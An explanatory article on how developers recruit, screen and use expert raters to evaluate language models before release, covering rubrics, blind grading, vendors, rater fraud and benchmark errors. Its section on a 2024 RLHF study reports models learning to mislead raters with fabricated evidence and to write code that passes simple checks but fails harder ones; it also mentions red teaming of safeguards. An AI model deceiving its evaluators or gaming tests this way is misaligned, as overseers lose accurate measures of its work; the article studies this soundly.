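# Expert raters in AI model evaluation before release: selection, rubrics, agreement and confidentiality

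## What expert raters do before a model is released

Expert raters are people paid to judge a language model's output against instructions, and chosen for their training or professional experience in the subject. A physician might read what the model tells a patient, or a tax adviser might check its advice on a house sale, and each records a verdict in a form that can be counted. Developers, the companies that build language models, buy much of this work before they release a new model because most professional writing has no automatic test. A program can check whether code runs, but not whether a financial analysis is any good.

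ChatGPT owed its fluency to thousands of workers at firms such as Scale AI and Surge AI, who wrote sample replies and scored the chatbot's best ones, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature. When people in the industry began to worry that such scoring produced models that sounded clever but weren't reliable, developers turned to credentialed professionals and paid billions of dollars for written standards of good work in each field. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) describes the result as lucrative but bleak for white-collar workers.

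### One evaluation from start to finish

An evaluation begins with the choice of a checkpoint, a saved version of the model. Developers keep working on the model during testing, so the version testers judge may differ from the one the public gets. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company's report on tests of that model, came out on 7 August 2025, but its results from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, are for versions labelled 13 July and 26 July. The problem was worse in an earlier SecureBio test of ChatGPT agent, a version of OpenAI's chatbot that can browse the web and run code, because the product apparently changed during the test. OpenAI reported in that product's system card that the agent stopped working through long chains of searches, answered after about fifteen seconds of reasoning and scored below an older model.

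The next step is to assemble the prompts, the requests that the model will answer. Professionals may write them from their own work, the developer may supply a fixed set, or the raters may make them up as they go. The model's settings also matter. In its severe-risk tests of GPT-5, OpenAI had the model write at greater length than it does at the "high" setting available to customers, and warned that this can shift results.

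The developer combines the raters' judgements into one figure, such as an average score or the share of comparisons that the new model won. In one GPT-5 exercise, OpenAI normalised the ratings by conversation and by rater before computing that share, presumably so that a few prolific raters would not dominate. Experts also do work other than rating answers. For one set of biology questions, OpenAI wrote the marking scheme with outside specialists, had a language model apply it, and checked that model's marks against the view of a trusted biosecurity expert. For another set, 19 scientists with doctorates took the test to provide a human score for comparison.

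Finally, the results reach the people who decide on the release, sometimes only days before it. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives an unusually exact timetable. The group got access on 26 October 2026 and delivered preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI sent updated launch candidates on 6 November, SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and the model came out on 17 November. The assessment combined benchmarks with questioning by the group's virologists. SecureBio's most consequential finding was that an early variant, tested with some outer protections switched off, seldom refused a certain class of dangerous request. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that did refuse.

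Outside testing can change a model before launch, but for some dangers, testing just before launch is too late. METR, a nonprofit that assesses catastrophic risks from AI, studied GPT-5's capacity for autonomous action for the model's system card. It pointed out that if it had found a serious risk, the best time to act would already have passed, because the developer can use the model internally, and thieves can steal it, before the public sees it.

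### Four ways to record a judgement

Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of AI systems on tax work, includes a case about a homeowner, Anna, who moved out of her condo in August 2024 and wants to know whether to close a sale in October 2026 or January 2027. The AI system correctly replied that either date would satisfy the residence requirement for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains, but it left out a deadline. Under the usual rule, a seller must have lived in the home for two of the five years before the sale, so Anna stops qualifying around the end of August 2027 and could lose the tax break if the sale is delayed past then.

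A tax adviser asked to give that reply a single score might choose six out of ten. The score is quick to collect and easy to average, but it does not show the developer what went wrong, and a stricter colleague could give a four for the same judgment. In a pairwise comparison, the adviser sees two replies to Anna and picks the better one or calls a tie. The adviser would probably prefer a reply that mentions August 2027 to one that does not. The comparison does not show whether the preferred reply is good enough to send to a client, because both might be poor.

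A rubric splits the verdict into a written list of criteria, often weighted. The adviser would mark "states that both dates qualify" as met and "warns that eligibility ends in August 2027" as not met. *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 7,000 such pairs of a response and a criterion, judged by people with professional knowledge. The adviser can mark the missing deadline on a rubric only if its writer thought to include it. In a free comment, the adviser can write that Anna must close before September 2027 even if nobody foresaw the point. Comments are slow to read and hard to add up, however, so some organisers also collect judgements they can count. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's comparison of models with professionals in 44 occupations, graders ranked pieces of work and justified the ranking in writing.

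### Blind grading and vendors

A rater who knows that an answer comes from a favourite product, or from a fellow professional, may grade it leniently. Organisers try to prevent this with blind grading, in which the rater does not learn who or what produced the output. Blinding is often incomplete. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from filenames but acknowledged that graders might still guess the source. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude frequently wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. The researchers could not have hidden these traits without editing the work they wanted graded.

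Many raters work for a vendor, a firm that recruits, manages and pays them on a developer's behalf, and never deal with the developer directly. Mercor, a vendor whose clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic, says about 30,000 professionals work through it each week, according to 凤凰网. One of them, called Katya in the feature, joined several hundred people who wrote questions that a user might ask a chatbot, composed an ideal answer to each and listed in detail what made it ideal. A task took hours, and other workers then reviewed the result. Managers referred only to "the client", and nobody told Katya whose model it was or what the project was for.

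Blind grading hides where an answer came from so that its origin doesn't bias the grader's verdict. This rater lacked different information, because the vendor didn't tell her whether her work tested a model, trained it or did both, presumably to protect the client's confidentiality.

### Subject-matter expert probing

In some evaluations, the experts choose the questions as well as judge the answers. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) calls this subject-matter expert probing, in which specialists work directly with the model on tasks from their field and assess it through a survey. In an early version, six biology experts spent a week answering long questions with the help of OpenAI's o1 model. OpenAI reported that all six found it significantly more useful than the internet alone.

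For ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, OpenAI wanted to know whether the model could bring a motivated novice much closer to competence in dangerous biological work. It invited biology experts to work through their own scenarios from beginning to end and score how much the model would help an expert like themselves compared with a less experienced novice. The experts used a "helpful-only" version of the model, trained to answer any request, including harmful ones, so they could gauge what the model was able to do without being blocked by refusals.

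The ChatGPT agent card reports that seven experts each spent three to five hours with the model. They rated its success on the tasks they attempted at about 7.7 on average, on a scale from 1 to 10. They judged it equal to a specialist on tasks that required knowledge and weaker on tasks that required operating software tools, possibly because of incomplete responses and technical glitches. They thought it would particularly help graduate students and researchers from other disciplines who already had laboratory experience. They expected beginners to still lack practical skill and judgement, and thought errors in the model's advice could set back even a semi-experienced person by months. They saw a resourceful, persistent novice as the real threat.

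The panel had only seven people, and the average covers tasks they picked themselves. A more serious problem is that the panel was forecasting what less skilled people would manage. The same card reports a test in which such people, who had no background in biosafety and included contractors a vendor had recruited from other sciences, took written quizzes with and without ChatGPT agent. Average scores were 50.5% with the agent and 44.7% without it on one quiz, and 36.9% with it and 37.8% without it on the other, so OpenAI concluded that the agent had no large effect. This result does not refute the panel's forecast, because the quiz-takers used a pre-release version of the product while the experts used a model with its refusals removed, and the study had the statistical power to detect only a large effect.

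Larger trials have since measured novices directly, with differing results. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes 153 people with minimal laboratory experience who attempted five tasks over eight weeks. Access to mid-2025 models did not substantially increase their completion of complex procedures, though it was associated with a modest benefit. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that on biology tasks done at a computer, novices with language models outperformed novices with only the internet, and even outperformed experts. Help with computer tasks apparently does not carry over fully to laboratory work, and an expert who spends an afternoon typing to a model has to guess at the difference. Where a measurement exists, it should outweigh that guess, but the time between a late checkpoint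 and a launch is long enough for an expert panel and too short for an eight-week trial.

OpenAI counted the experts' views in its overall assessment for both launches. As a precaution, it applied to ChatGPT agent the safeguards meant for models that can meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, although it had no definitive evidence that this model could. The system card does not state how much weight OpenAI gave the panel's views in that decision relative to the benchmarks and the outside assessments.

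### Red teaming and training feedback

OpenAI separates expert probing from red teaming, in which testers play the attacker and try to break a model's safeguards. For ChatGPT agent it ran both. Sixteen red teamers, all with doctorates relevant to biosafety, tried to get harmful material past the product's defences and made 179 submissions. Sixteen of these exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds, and the company either patched the weakness or decided on review that the content was allowed. The red teamers had similar credentials to the seven-expert panel, but they tested whether the defences held, while the panel assessed how much the model could do without them. A model's defences can be strong or weak however capable it is.

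In practice, the label "red teaming" is used loosely, and a single exercise can serve to attack a model, measure it and improve it. To find out whether GPT-5 would be useful for planning violent attacks, OpenAI engaged 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence, law enforcement and security, and called them red teamers. In blind pairwise comparisons, they saw anonymous replies from GPT-5's reasoning model and the older o3, and rated which was safer. They rated GPT-5's model safer 65.1% of the time, which doesn't show whether either model was safe enough. OpenAI also used the data to refine its safeguards.

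Developers also pay for judgements to train models, often from the same people using the same forms. A rubric for Anna's question can measure whether a finished model mentions the deadline, or train a model to mention it by rewarding each criterion met. Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that the company spent two years building infrastructure "to train and evaluate frontier models". Descriptions of finished products don't separate the two uses either. HIT Consultant (2026) reports that a network of 260 licensed physicians contributed to the research behind OpenAI's GPT-5.2 models for healthcare, and that physicians red-teamed the models. OpenAI worked with industry experts "to design and evaluate" GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a model for life-science research.

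If the same criteria shaped both a model's training and its test, a high score may partly reflect training on those criteria. A developer can keep the two separate by testing with new prompts and different raters, but readers can seldom tell from a system card whether it did.

### Which evidence is public

System cards are the main public record of tests on unreleased checkpoints, and the developer decides what goes into them. OpenAI says it shared its expert probing in the cards for both ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. The ChatGPT agent card has a section on the expert panel, but the overview of biological evaluations in the GPT-5 card doesn't list one. Some outside assessors publish their own reports, but those who work with OpenAI sign non-disclosure agreements, and the company reviews and approves what they publish.

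Published benchmarks such as GDPval explain far more about how raters work, but they mostly cover models already on the market. The same is true of *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), which tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI and found that none met its standard for an employee. Interviews with raters describe the projects from the inside, but a rater in Katya's position cannot say whether the model she worked on had been released.

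Routine vendor projects on unreleased checkpoints are almost entirely private. Developers do not normally publish the instructions, rubrics, individual scores or comments from these projects, or the results for checkpoints they discarded.

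## How expert raters are recruited and screened

OpenAI's system cards give the number and background of the people who test its unreleased models, but little information about how the company found them or tested their knowledge. The fullest public account of selection comes from GDPval, for which Patwardhan and colleagues recruited professionals to judge released models. Interviews and leaked documents provide some further details.

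A careful organiser decides what expertise the job needs, finds candidates, checks their credentials, interviews them, trains them, tests them and then monitors their work. Each step screens out some unsuitable people but misses others.

### Defining the expertise

Patwardhan and colleagues chose 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP. Within those sectors, they selected the mostly digital occupations with the highest total earnings. An occupation counted as digital if an OpenAI model classified at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency, as possible to do on a computer. Experts needed at least four years of experience in the specific occupation and sector, as defined in a US Department of Labor database, and had an average of 14 years.

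The organisers also wanted a strong résumé showing professional recognition, promotion and management responsibilities. Employers treat these as signs of expertise, but such criteria favour people who rose into management. A nurse with 25 years on the wards who manages no one might judge advice to patients better than her manager, yet have a weaker application. Organisers presumably rely on job titles and years of service because they can verify them, but these credentials may not predict whether someone can tell a good answer from a bad one.

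### Finding candidates

Recruiters find many raters on LinkedIn. Katya, the Mercor rater in 凤凰网's feature, had been a freelance journalist and then a content marketer, until AI automated much of that work. She clicked on a LinkedIn post from a firm called Crossing Hurdles offering copywriting work from $45 an hour. It led to a Mercor page with instructions to turn on her camera and talk to an AI interviewer named Melvin. She found this extremely suspicious and closed the tab. Weeks later, still out of work, she received an invitation to apply to Mercor, looked the company up and applied.

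GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company that supplies raters for Google's AI products, recruited through some 90 smaller contractors, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *These English PhDs helped train Google's AI bot*, which is based on interviews with half a dozen people who had worked there. The contractors' recruiters sent large numbers of messages to people whose LinkedIn profiles mentioned writing, editing or a humanities doctorate. One recruiter promised a Monitor reporter a job with Google and pushed for a start within the week. Because people write their own profiles, recruiters at this stage have only the candidate's word for these qualifications.

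There appears to be no published study of whom this kind of recruitment leaves out, but it probably misses professionals without a public profile, who never get the message, and busy ones, such as surgeons with full operating lists, who have little reason to answer it. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports that the people who take such work include professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, full-time workers with a second job in the evenings, and recent graduates with advanced degrees and poor job prospects. People who lose their jobs keep their expertise, but a panel made up largely of people between jobs or new to a field may not share the views of the wider profession, especially where practice varies with seniority or employer.

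GDPval's organisers tried to recruit from a range of company sizes, locations and sub-specialties, with at least five qualified professionals in each occupation. Five is a small sample of all the country's accountants or nurses. The past employers named in the paper are mostly large and famous, including Goldman Sachs, Massachusetts General Hospital and the US Department of Defense, but the list is partial and may favour the best known.

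### Checking credentials and identity

GDPval required a background check, and so did Mercor when it hired Katya. Such a check can confirm that a named person held a job, a degree or a licence, but it can't guarantee that the same person will be the one doing the work a month later.

People exploit this gap by trading accounts. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes an experiment in which a man called Felix tried to open an account on Outlier, a platform for AI-training work, using someone else's Spanish phone number. Platforms try to verify where workers are and block commercial VPNs, which disguise a user's location. Felix instead used a residential proxy, which makes a connection appear to come from an ordinary home. Outlier then texted the Spanish phone and requested photo identification, at which point the investigators stopped. The checks would have examined a real phone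 and a real identity document without showing who was going to do the work.

The trade in accounts seems to be large. Briefly's *AI training is booming*, a summary of a Business Insider investigation, reports that at least 100 Facebook groups offered accounts for sale and that about 40 of the groups were later removed. Some of the accounts are fake, so the number of groups is weak evidence of how many raters are impostors. The evidence also concerns borrowed identities on general platforms, and there seem to be no good public figures on forged degrees or licences. Still, if a vendor attaches qualifications to an account, anyone who buys the account will appear to hold them.

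### Interviews, training and the quiz

An interview lets the organiser check a candidate's face against an identity document and find out whether the candidate can talk sensibly about their own career. GDPval held its interviews by video. At Mercor, Katya was interviewed by a disembodied male voice that asked specific questions about her résumé. According to the trade site Outsource Accelerator, Mercor sometimes also requires candidates to share their screens, which would make it harder for them to read answers from a chatbot. But an interview is a poor way to find out whether a candidate will grade carefully, even one who talks well about tax.

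GDPval's experts then had to complete training and pass a quiz. A quiz can show whether candidates understand the instructions and know the basics. It is less useful for testing them on the hard cases that make experts necessary, because quiz questions need agreed answers. It also measures their attention on only one day, when they have a strong reason to concentrate.

Samples of real work are better evidence, and GDPval used them to choose its reviewers. It selected fewer than 10% of applicants to write tasks. At first, the researchers read every task. They then trained the people who consistently wrote good ones as reviewers, and later promoted the best reviewers to lead the others. A generalist checked that each task met the project's requirements, someone from the same occupation checked that it was realistic and could be completed, and a third reviewer worked with the writer until it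 was good enough. Each task received at least three human reviews, and the average was five.

Commercial projects can recruit raters much faster. Mercor cancelled Katya's first project within days of her joining. Her next offer, to assess chatbot conversations with real users, arrived on a Sunday evening with instructions to sign a contract and then join an introductory video call 45 minutes later. Many of the conversations seemed to come from people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising English, and she had to judge how well the chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was appropriate. A professional writer could probably do this with little preparation, but the same timetable would be alarming for questions about drug doses.

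### How GDPval's experts graded

Patwardhan and colleagues brought in additional experts from each occupation to do the grading. The paper gives entry requirements for the whole project but the 10% figure only for task writers, so the graders may have gone through a less competitive selection.

Each grader received the original request, any reference files and the unlabelled pieces of work, at least one of which was usually by a human professional. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The first time an expert graded a particular task, it took an average of 109 minutes according to monitoring software, and the researchers valued that time at $86 using median wages. They thought the true market cost was probably higher, because their experts were unusually experienced.

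The researchers ran each model three times on each of 220 tasks and had three people grade each result. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, or nearly 2,000 hours of professional time if each takes an hour, although ranking several pieces in one sitting would reduce the total. Few developers could repeat this for every checkpoint in the weeks before a launch.

The design gave someone from the relevant occupation time to open the files and check the figures. The grading was not fully blind, because a model's style could still identify it, and the graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time on the paper's measure.

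### Google's raters at GlobalLogic

GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary, employs people to rate and rewrite answers from Google products such as the Gemini chatbot. It is unclear from public accounts how much of this work involves unreleased checkpoints.

Ricardo Levario had spent almost a decade working in elementary schools when a LinkedIn recruiter looking for teachers contacted him in 2023. He became one of the first 25 "super raters", GlobalLogic's higher tier, according to *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025). By that summer the company was hiring up to 20 people a week, and it turned to staffing agencies when that was not enough. It eventually had as many as 2,000 super raters, according to a Wired investigation cited in *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off* (Goreja, 2025).

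Super raters usually have a master's degree or a doctorate. Fraizer reports that generalist raters started at $16 an hour and that super raters received $20 or more for the same kind of work. Goreja reports that super raters earned $28 to $32 if GlobalLogic employed them directly, and $18 to $22 if they were hired through subcontractors to do the same job. By Goreja's figures, subcontracted super raters earned about two-thirds as much as direct employees, which matches Fraizer's account of what workers had left after the agencies took their share.

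Raters with higher degrees were also sometimes given work outside their subjects. Hayes Hightower Cooper, a former English teaching assistant at Vanderbilt University, told The Christian Science Monitor that he had worked on a question about the weaknesses of different petri dishes for growing black mould. He rated responses on grammar, clarity and sensitivity, among other things. He was well qualified to judge the grammar but was a layman in microbiology. A developer who saw only "rated by a super rater" would not know that he was rating outside his field.

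Workers also had little time for each task. One worker's written testimony, which seven colleagues co-signed, described close to a thousand tasks a day. Mariangela Mihai, an anthropologist, said that she and a team of four completed 12,000 in four days. If four people shared those equally over eight-hour days, each task took about 38 seconds, which is hardly enough to read a long answer, let alone look anything up. These tasks were far smaller than GDPval's, which took professionals an average of seven hours, so the two speeds are not directly comparable.

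Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a wider survey of 160 data workers in the United States, found similar problems. Among workers whose employers set an estimated time for each task, more than half said it was often too short to do the task accurately. Of all respondents, 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. The Alphabet Workers Union (2025), which was organising GlobalLogic's raters, helped to produce the survey, and dissatisfied workers may have been more likely to respond. The 87% figure suggests that the problem is common, but the true share could be much lower.

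GlobalLogic measured quality in at least some teams. Fraizer reports that the company expected content moderators to maintain 97% accuracy and forbade them to ask each other too many questions. If accuracy means matching a reference answer, this target catches careless workers, but it also penalises raters who know the subject better than whoever wrote the answer.

### The end of skipping

Under guidelines in force until December 2024, GlobalLogic raters were to skip a task if they lacked critical expertise, such as coding or mathematics. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* gives the example of a rater with no scientific background, who could decline a niche cardiology question.

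Google then changed the rule on skipping prompts, according to internal guidance that TechCrunch obtained. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* quotes the new wording as "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge". Raters were told to judge the parts they understood and add a note that they lacked knowledge of the area. They could still skip a task if much of the information was missing or it contained harmful material that required a special consent form. One contractor objected that the point of skipping had been to pass the question to someone better.

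Google replied that raters give useful feedback on style and format as well as content. It said the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but, taken together, help the company measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson added that the new wording would not necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because Google was asking raters to judge only what they understood.

This is a fair defence of some ratings, since a person who knows no cardiology can see that a table is broken or that an answer ignores half the question. The statement is less reassuring about evaluation, because it confirms that Google uses the ratings as a measurement. Raters who understood everything except the dose could give good marks to a confident, well-written answer that gets the dose wrong. Their notes would help if Google filtered out their judgements of medical content or sent those answers to a physician,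 but its published reply doesn't mention either.

The option to skip questions also helped screen raters with little extra effort. Recruiters cannot foresee every topic that users will raise, and the rater is often the first to discover that a question is beyond them. Self-assessment is unreliable, since some people overrate their knowledge and a worker paid by the task has a reason not to skip. Even so, when raters admit that they don't know a topic, the organiser learns something that a background check could not have shown.

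### Monitoring, and raters who use AI

Once work begins, vendors watch for impostors, carelessness and, increasingly, help from chatbots. Mercor's offer required Katya to install monitoring software on her computer. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that lawsuits against Mercor allege it monitored contractors' computers and shared the data with clients. A data breach had allegedly exposed recorded interviews, facial biometrics and screenshots. *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (Ciraolo, 2026) describes a report that accuses Outlier of tracking its workers and passing their data to third parties without consent. Screenshots may reveal a chatbot open in another window, but they are less useful for detecting one on a second device, such as a phone.

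Cox (2026) reports in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several contractors who worked on OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using AI. Cox drew on internal documents and interviews with three contractors on various OpenAI projects, which can involve more than ten thousand people. Related work that Cox had described a week earlier consisted of rating ChatGPT's replies in real users' conversations, so this evidence is largely about a released product. One contractor said people used AI "all the time" and that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands, but nobody has published a count.

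Other contractors looked for AI use in their colleagues' work by checking for repeated words, punctuation typical of AI (such as too many em dashes), and suspiciously fast completion. They posted examples in Slack channels and asked each other whether AI had written them. The instructions required reviewers to consider the overall pattern rather than a single clue, and banned AI-detection tools as unreliable. Reviewers could not use AI themselves, even for translation or grammar. They could not tell suspected colleagues what had raised suspicion, because that would make AI use easier to hide.

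This secrecy makes sense, but it gives a wrongly accused rater little to argue against, and some people do write quickly and use em dashes without AI. One of Cox's sources admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, told Cox that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it removes people immediately when it confirms a breach.

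All the clues except speed depend on written text, so reviewers are likely to catch AI use in comments and sample replies far more often than in plain pairwise comparisons. A long critique written by a chatbot shows the chatbot's style, but a rater who asks a chatbot which of two answers is better and then clicks on that answer leaves almost no evidence.

Cox mainly worries that models trained on text from other models may get worse. In an evaluation, the harm is instead that the developer mistakes a model's opinion for a human's. Patwardhan and colleagues found that an automated grader built on GPT-5 agreed less with human experts when it judged OpenAI's more capable models, which they linked to evidence that models often favour their own responses. A rater who secretly consults ChatGPT about a new OpenAI model could introduce the same bias without the developer knowing. If two raters on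 the same item both do this, they may well agree, and the developer would treat their agreement as independent confirmation. An openly automated grader is much less dangerous, because the developer can test it against human experts and allow for its faults.

Screening is even less effective against a qualified person who no longer cares. A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose answers at random or picked the worst one to sabotage the training. This person might have passed every check described above. An organiser can catch such a rater by mixing in questions with known answers or by comparing their ratings with other people's. Random answers are much harder to spot on questions where honest experts often disagree.

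## What expertise changes in a rating

A developer pays a physician far more to rate an answer than it pays a careful reader with no medical training. The extra money is well spent only if the physician's rating would be different and better. Testing whether it is better is hard, because the usual way to check a rating is to ask an expert.

### Professional translators and crowd workers

Translation offers an unusually clear comparison of expert and non-expert raters. WMT, an annual machine-translation contest, ranks systems by human ratings. To save money, it gets many of them from crowd workers, who do small online tasks and need no training in translation. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators re-rate the news translations from the 2020 contest. The study covered 1,418 segments translated from English into German and 2,000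 from Chinese into English. Each segment had ten translations, two or three by humans and the rest by machines.

The professionals marked every error by type and severity, and the researchers converted the marks into a score. That alone would not show what expertise does, since anyone who hunts for errors might reach a different verdict from someone who gives an overall impression. So a separate group of six professionals scored each segment from 0 to 6, and crowd workers used the same scale. This is how some of the Chinese-to-English versions fared:

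| Version | Contest rank | Crowd, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Rank by professionals' error marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | none | 5.09 (2nd) | 4.34 (1st) | 1st |
| Human B | 9th | 5.03 (7th) | 4.29 (2nd) | 2nd |
| VolcTrans | 1st | 5.04 (5th) | 4.03 (3rd) | 3rd |
| THUNLP | 8th | 5.11 (1st) | 3.98 (7th) | 7th |
| DiDi NLP | 2nd | 4.91 (9th) | 3.95 (9th) | 9th |

In the contest's ratings, a professional human translation came last of the nine versions rated, and the crowd rated a machine translation highest on the 0–6 scale. But both groups of professionals rated the two human translations highest. The professionals were also harsher and separated the versions more widely. For English into German, their average scores for the ten versions spanned 1.84 points, compared with 0.46 for the crowd.

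The crowd did better in German, where it ranked two ordinary human translations first and second. Linguists had reworded a third human translation as much as they could, and the crowd ranked it fifth, behind two machine translation systems, while professionals ranked it third. Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers prefer literal translations because those are easier to check.

This shows a difference but not necessarily an improvement, because the researchers treated the professionals' error marks as the standard. There are good reasons to believe the professionals, even though translators might simply like the conventions of their trade. Most of the major errors were mistranslations, which anyone who reads both languages can check. Two separate groups of professionals using different methods produced nearly the same ranking. Even the automatic metrics, programs that score translations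 without human help, mostly agreed with the professionals' ranking better than the contest's human ratings did. The comparison is weaker because each segment got three professional scores and only one from the crowd. That would make the crowd's ranking noisier, though it would not explain why the crowd was so generous.

Expertise probably matters more as models improve. Anyone can see that a garbled translation is bad, but noticing a single wrong term in a fluent one takes a reader who knows the term. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) points out that the studies supporting the use of crowd workers tested older, weaker systems, so their findings might not hold for newer ones.

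Freitag's result doesn't establish how much expertise changes ratings in medicine, law or science. The gap between experts and others may well be wider in these fields, because a bilingual crowd worker can compare a translation with the original, while a lay reader of a drug recommendation has nothing to compare it with. But professional standards in medicine are also less settled than the meaning of a Chinese sentence, so physicians' ratings may differ from each other as well as from those of lay readers.

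### When the model outscores the physicians

The translators in 2020 were better than the systems they judged, but many expert raters can no longer assume this. In April 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, a test of replies to clinicians' questions (Hicks, Trofimov et al., 2026). The test covers released products, but OpenAI faces the same problem with its unreleased ones.

According to *MDIA* (2026), which tested a diagnostic system on the benchmark, OpenAI selected the 525 tasks from 15,079 conversations by physicians in 50 countries and 26 specialties. In each task, the model writes the next reply to a clinician and is scored with a rubric that physicians wrote for that case. In about a third of the cases, physicians were trying to expose a model's weaknesses. For comparison, physicians with the relevant specialty also answered every task, with web access and no time limit.

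Physicians scored 43.7 on OpenAI's test of clinical tasks, as Becker's Physician Leadership reports in *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of the product built for medical work, and 48.1 without it. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43.8, and Grok 4.2 scored 36.1. OpenAI built the test, and a rival's choice of tasks or criteria might have produced a different order. The selection doesn't obviously favour the models, though, since the hardest conversations were overrepresented by a factor of 3.5.

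The physicians' score of 43.7 doesn't mean that they mishandled most of the cases. A rubric may list a dozen things that a good reply should contain, and a specialist answering a colleague might leave out several as too obvious to mention, while models tend to include everything. The scoring partly allows for this by adjusting for the length of the reply. *InclusionMed* (2026), a study that used the benchmark, notes that length can influence automated evaluations.

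Physicians wrote both the rubrics and the losing answers. They were evidently more reliable at describing a good answer than at writing one, so their ratings still have value when a model writes better answers than they do. But because a rubric gives credit only for what its writer thought to include, a high score means the model meets physicians' standards more fully than physicians do. It does not show whether the model's answers draw on knowledge physicians lack.

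An expert in this position can still check an answer against a source, which requires careful reading and enough training to understand the source, but not superior knowledge of the whole subject. A physician can see that the model misread a kidney result in the patient's record, and a lawyer can see that a cited judgment contradicts the model's claim. Experts also know from experience whether an answer would work in practice. A treatment plan may be correct on paper but useless in a rural clinic that doesn't stock the drug, or for a patient who will not take tablets four times a day.

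A correct but unfamiliar answer is much harder to judge, because it looks the same to the rater as a confident mistake and the natural response is to mark it down. In a pairwise comparison between two checkpoints, the better one could lose because its answers more often contain claims the rater has never heard. The crowd workers' low opinion of the reworded German translation may have been a mild case of this. A physician could presumably make the same error when judging a model that has absorbed far more of the literature than the physician has.

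### Answers that persuade without being right

Raters can also make the opposite mistake and approve something that is wrong. The risk grows when a developer has trained the model to win approval. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers collect human judgements, train a second model to predict them, and then train the original model to score well on those predictions.

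In one task, the model answered a question about a long passage by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. The raters were 35 people hired online, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students. They could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which option was correct. In the other task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run it to check. The researchers knew the right answers, paid bonuses for accuracy, and did not tell raters whether the model had produced an output before or after the training.

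Training the model raised raters' approval of its answers but hardly made the answers more correct. Approval rose by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points on the reading task, depending on which imitation of human judgement the researchers used, and by 14.3 points on the programming task. In the 6.0-point case, raters accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before the training and 65.1% after it. Their overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

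The models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to build consistent arguments on a subtle fallacy. In the programming task, pilot raters had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers imitated them by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests available. After training, the models wrote less readable programs that passed the raters' tests but failed harder ones.

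The experiment used two small models, both far weaker than anything a leading developer would release in 2026, and its raters were not specialists. The time limit was so short that a rater would have had to read more than a thousand words a minute to finish an average passage of about 5,000 tokens. An expert with more time would surely have caught more. But the same mechanism applies to experts, because they also overlook things, and training rewards whatever the judges overlook.

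The finding matters most to a developer that uses similar raters to train a model and then to evaluate it. Approval could rise from one checkpoint to the next because the model has improved, or because it has learned what the raters fail to check. The developer can tell the two apart by including some questions with known answers and checking whether correctness rises with approval.

### Errors in questions that experts reviewed

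Experts make mistakes even when they judge each other's work rather than answers from a model trained to please them. The best evidence comes from difficult exams for AI, in which specialists write the questions and official answers and other specialists review them. Every model's score depends on these official answers, which are expert judgements made in advance.

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 public questions by nearly 1,000 contributors, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes. Reviewers with graduate degrees in the field then checked the submissions. In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) acknowledge that they did not expect these reviewers to verify every solution in full. In an audit, students from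 top American universities worked through a sample of 200 questions, and the estimated rate of expert disagreement was 15.4%.

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for science, concluded that about 29% of the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam had answers that were wrong or misleading according to published research. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question. The organisers' own review of biology, chemistry and health questions found disagreement on about 18%. The organisers objected that outsiders sometimes misunderstood a question's design, and that some answers came from a contributor's own experiments and were hard to confirm in the literature.

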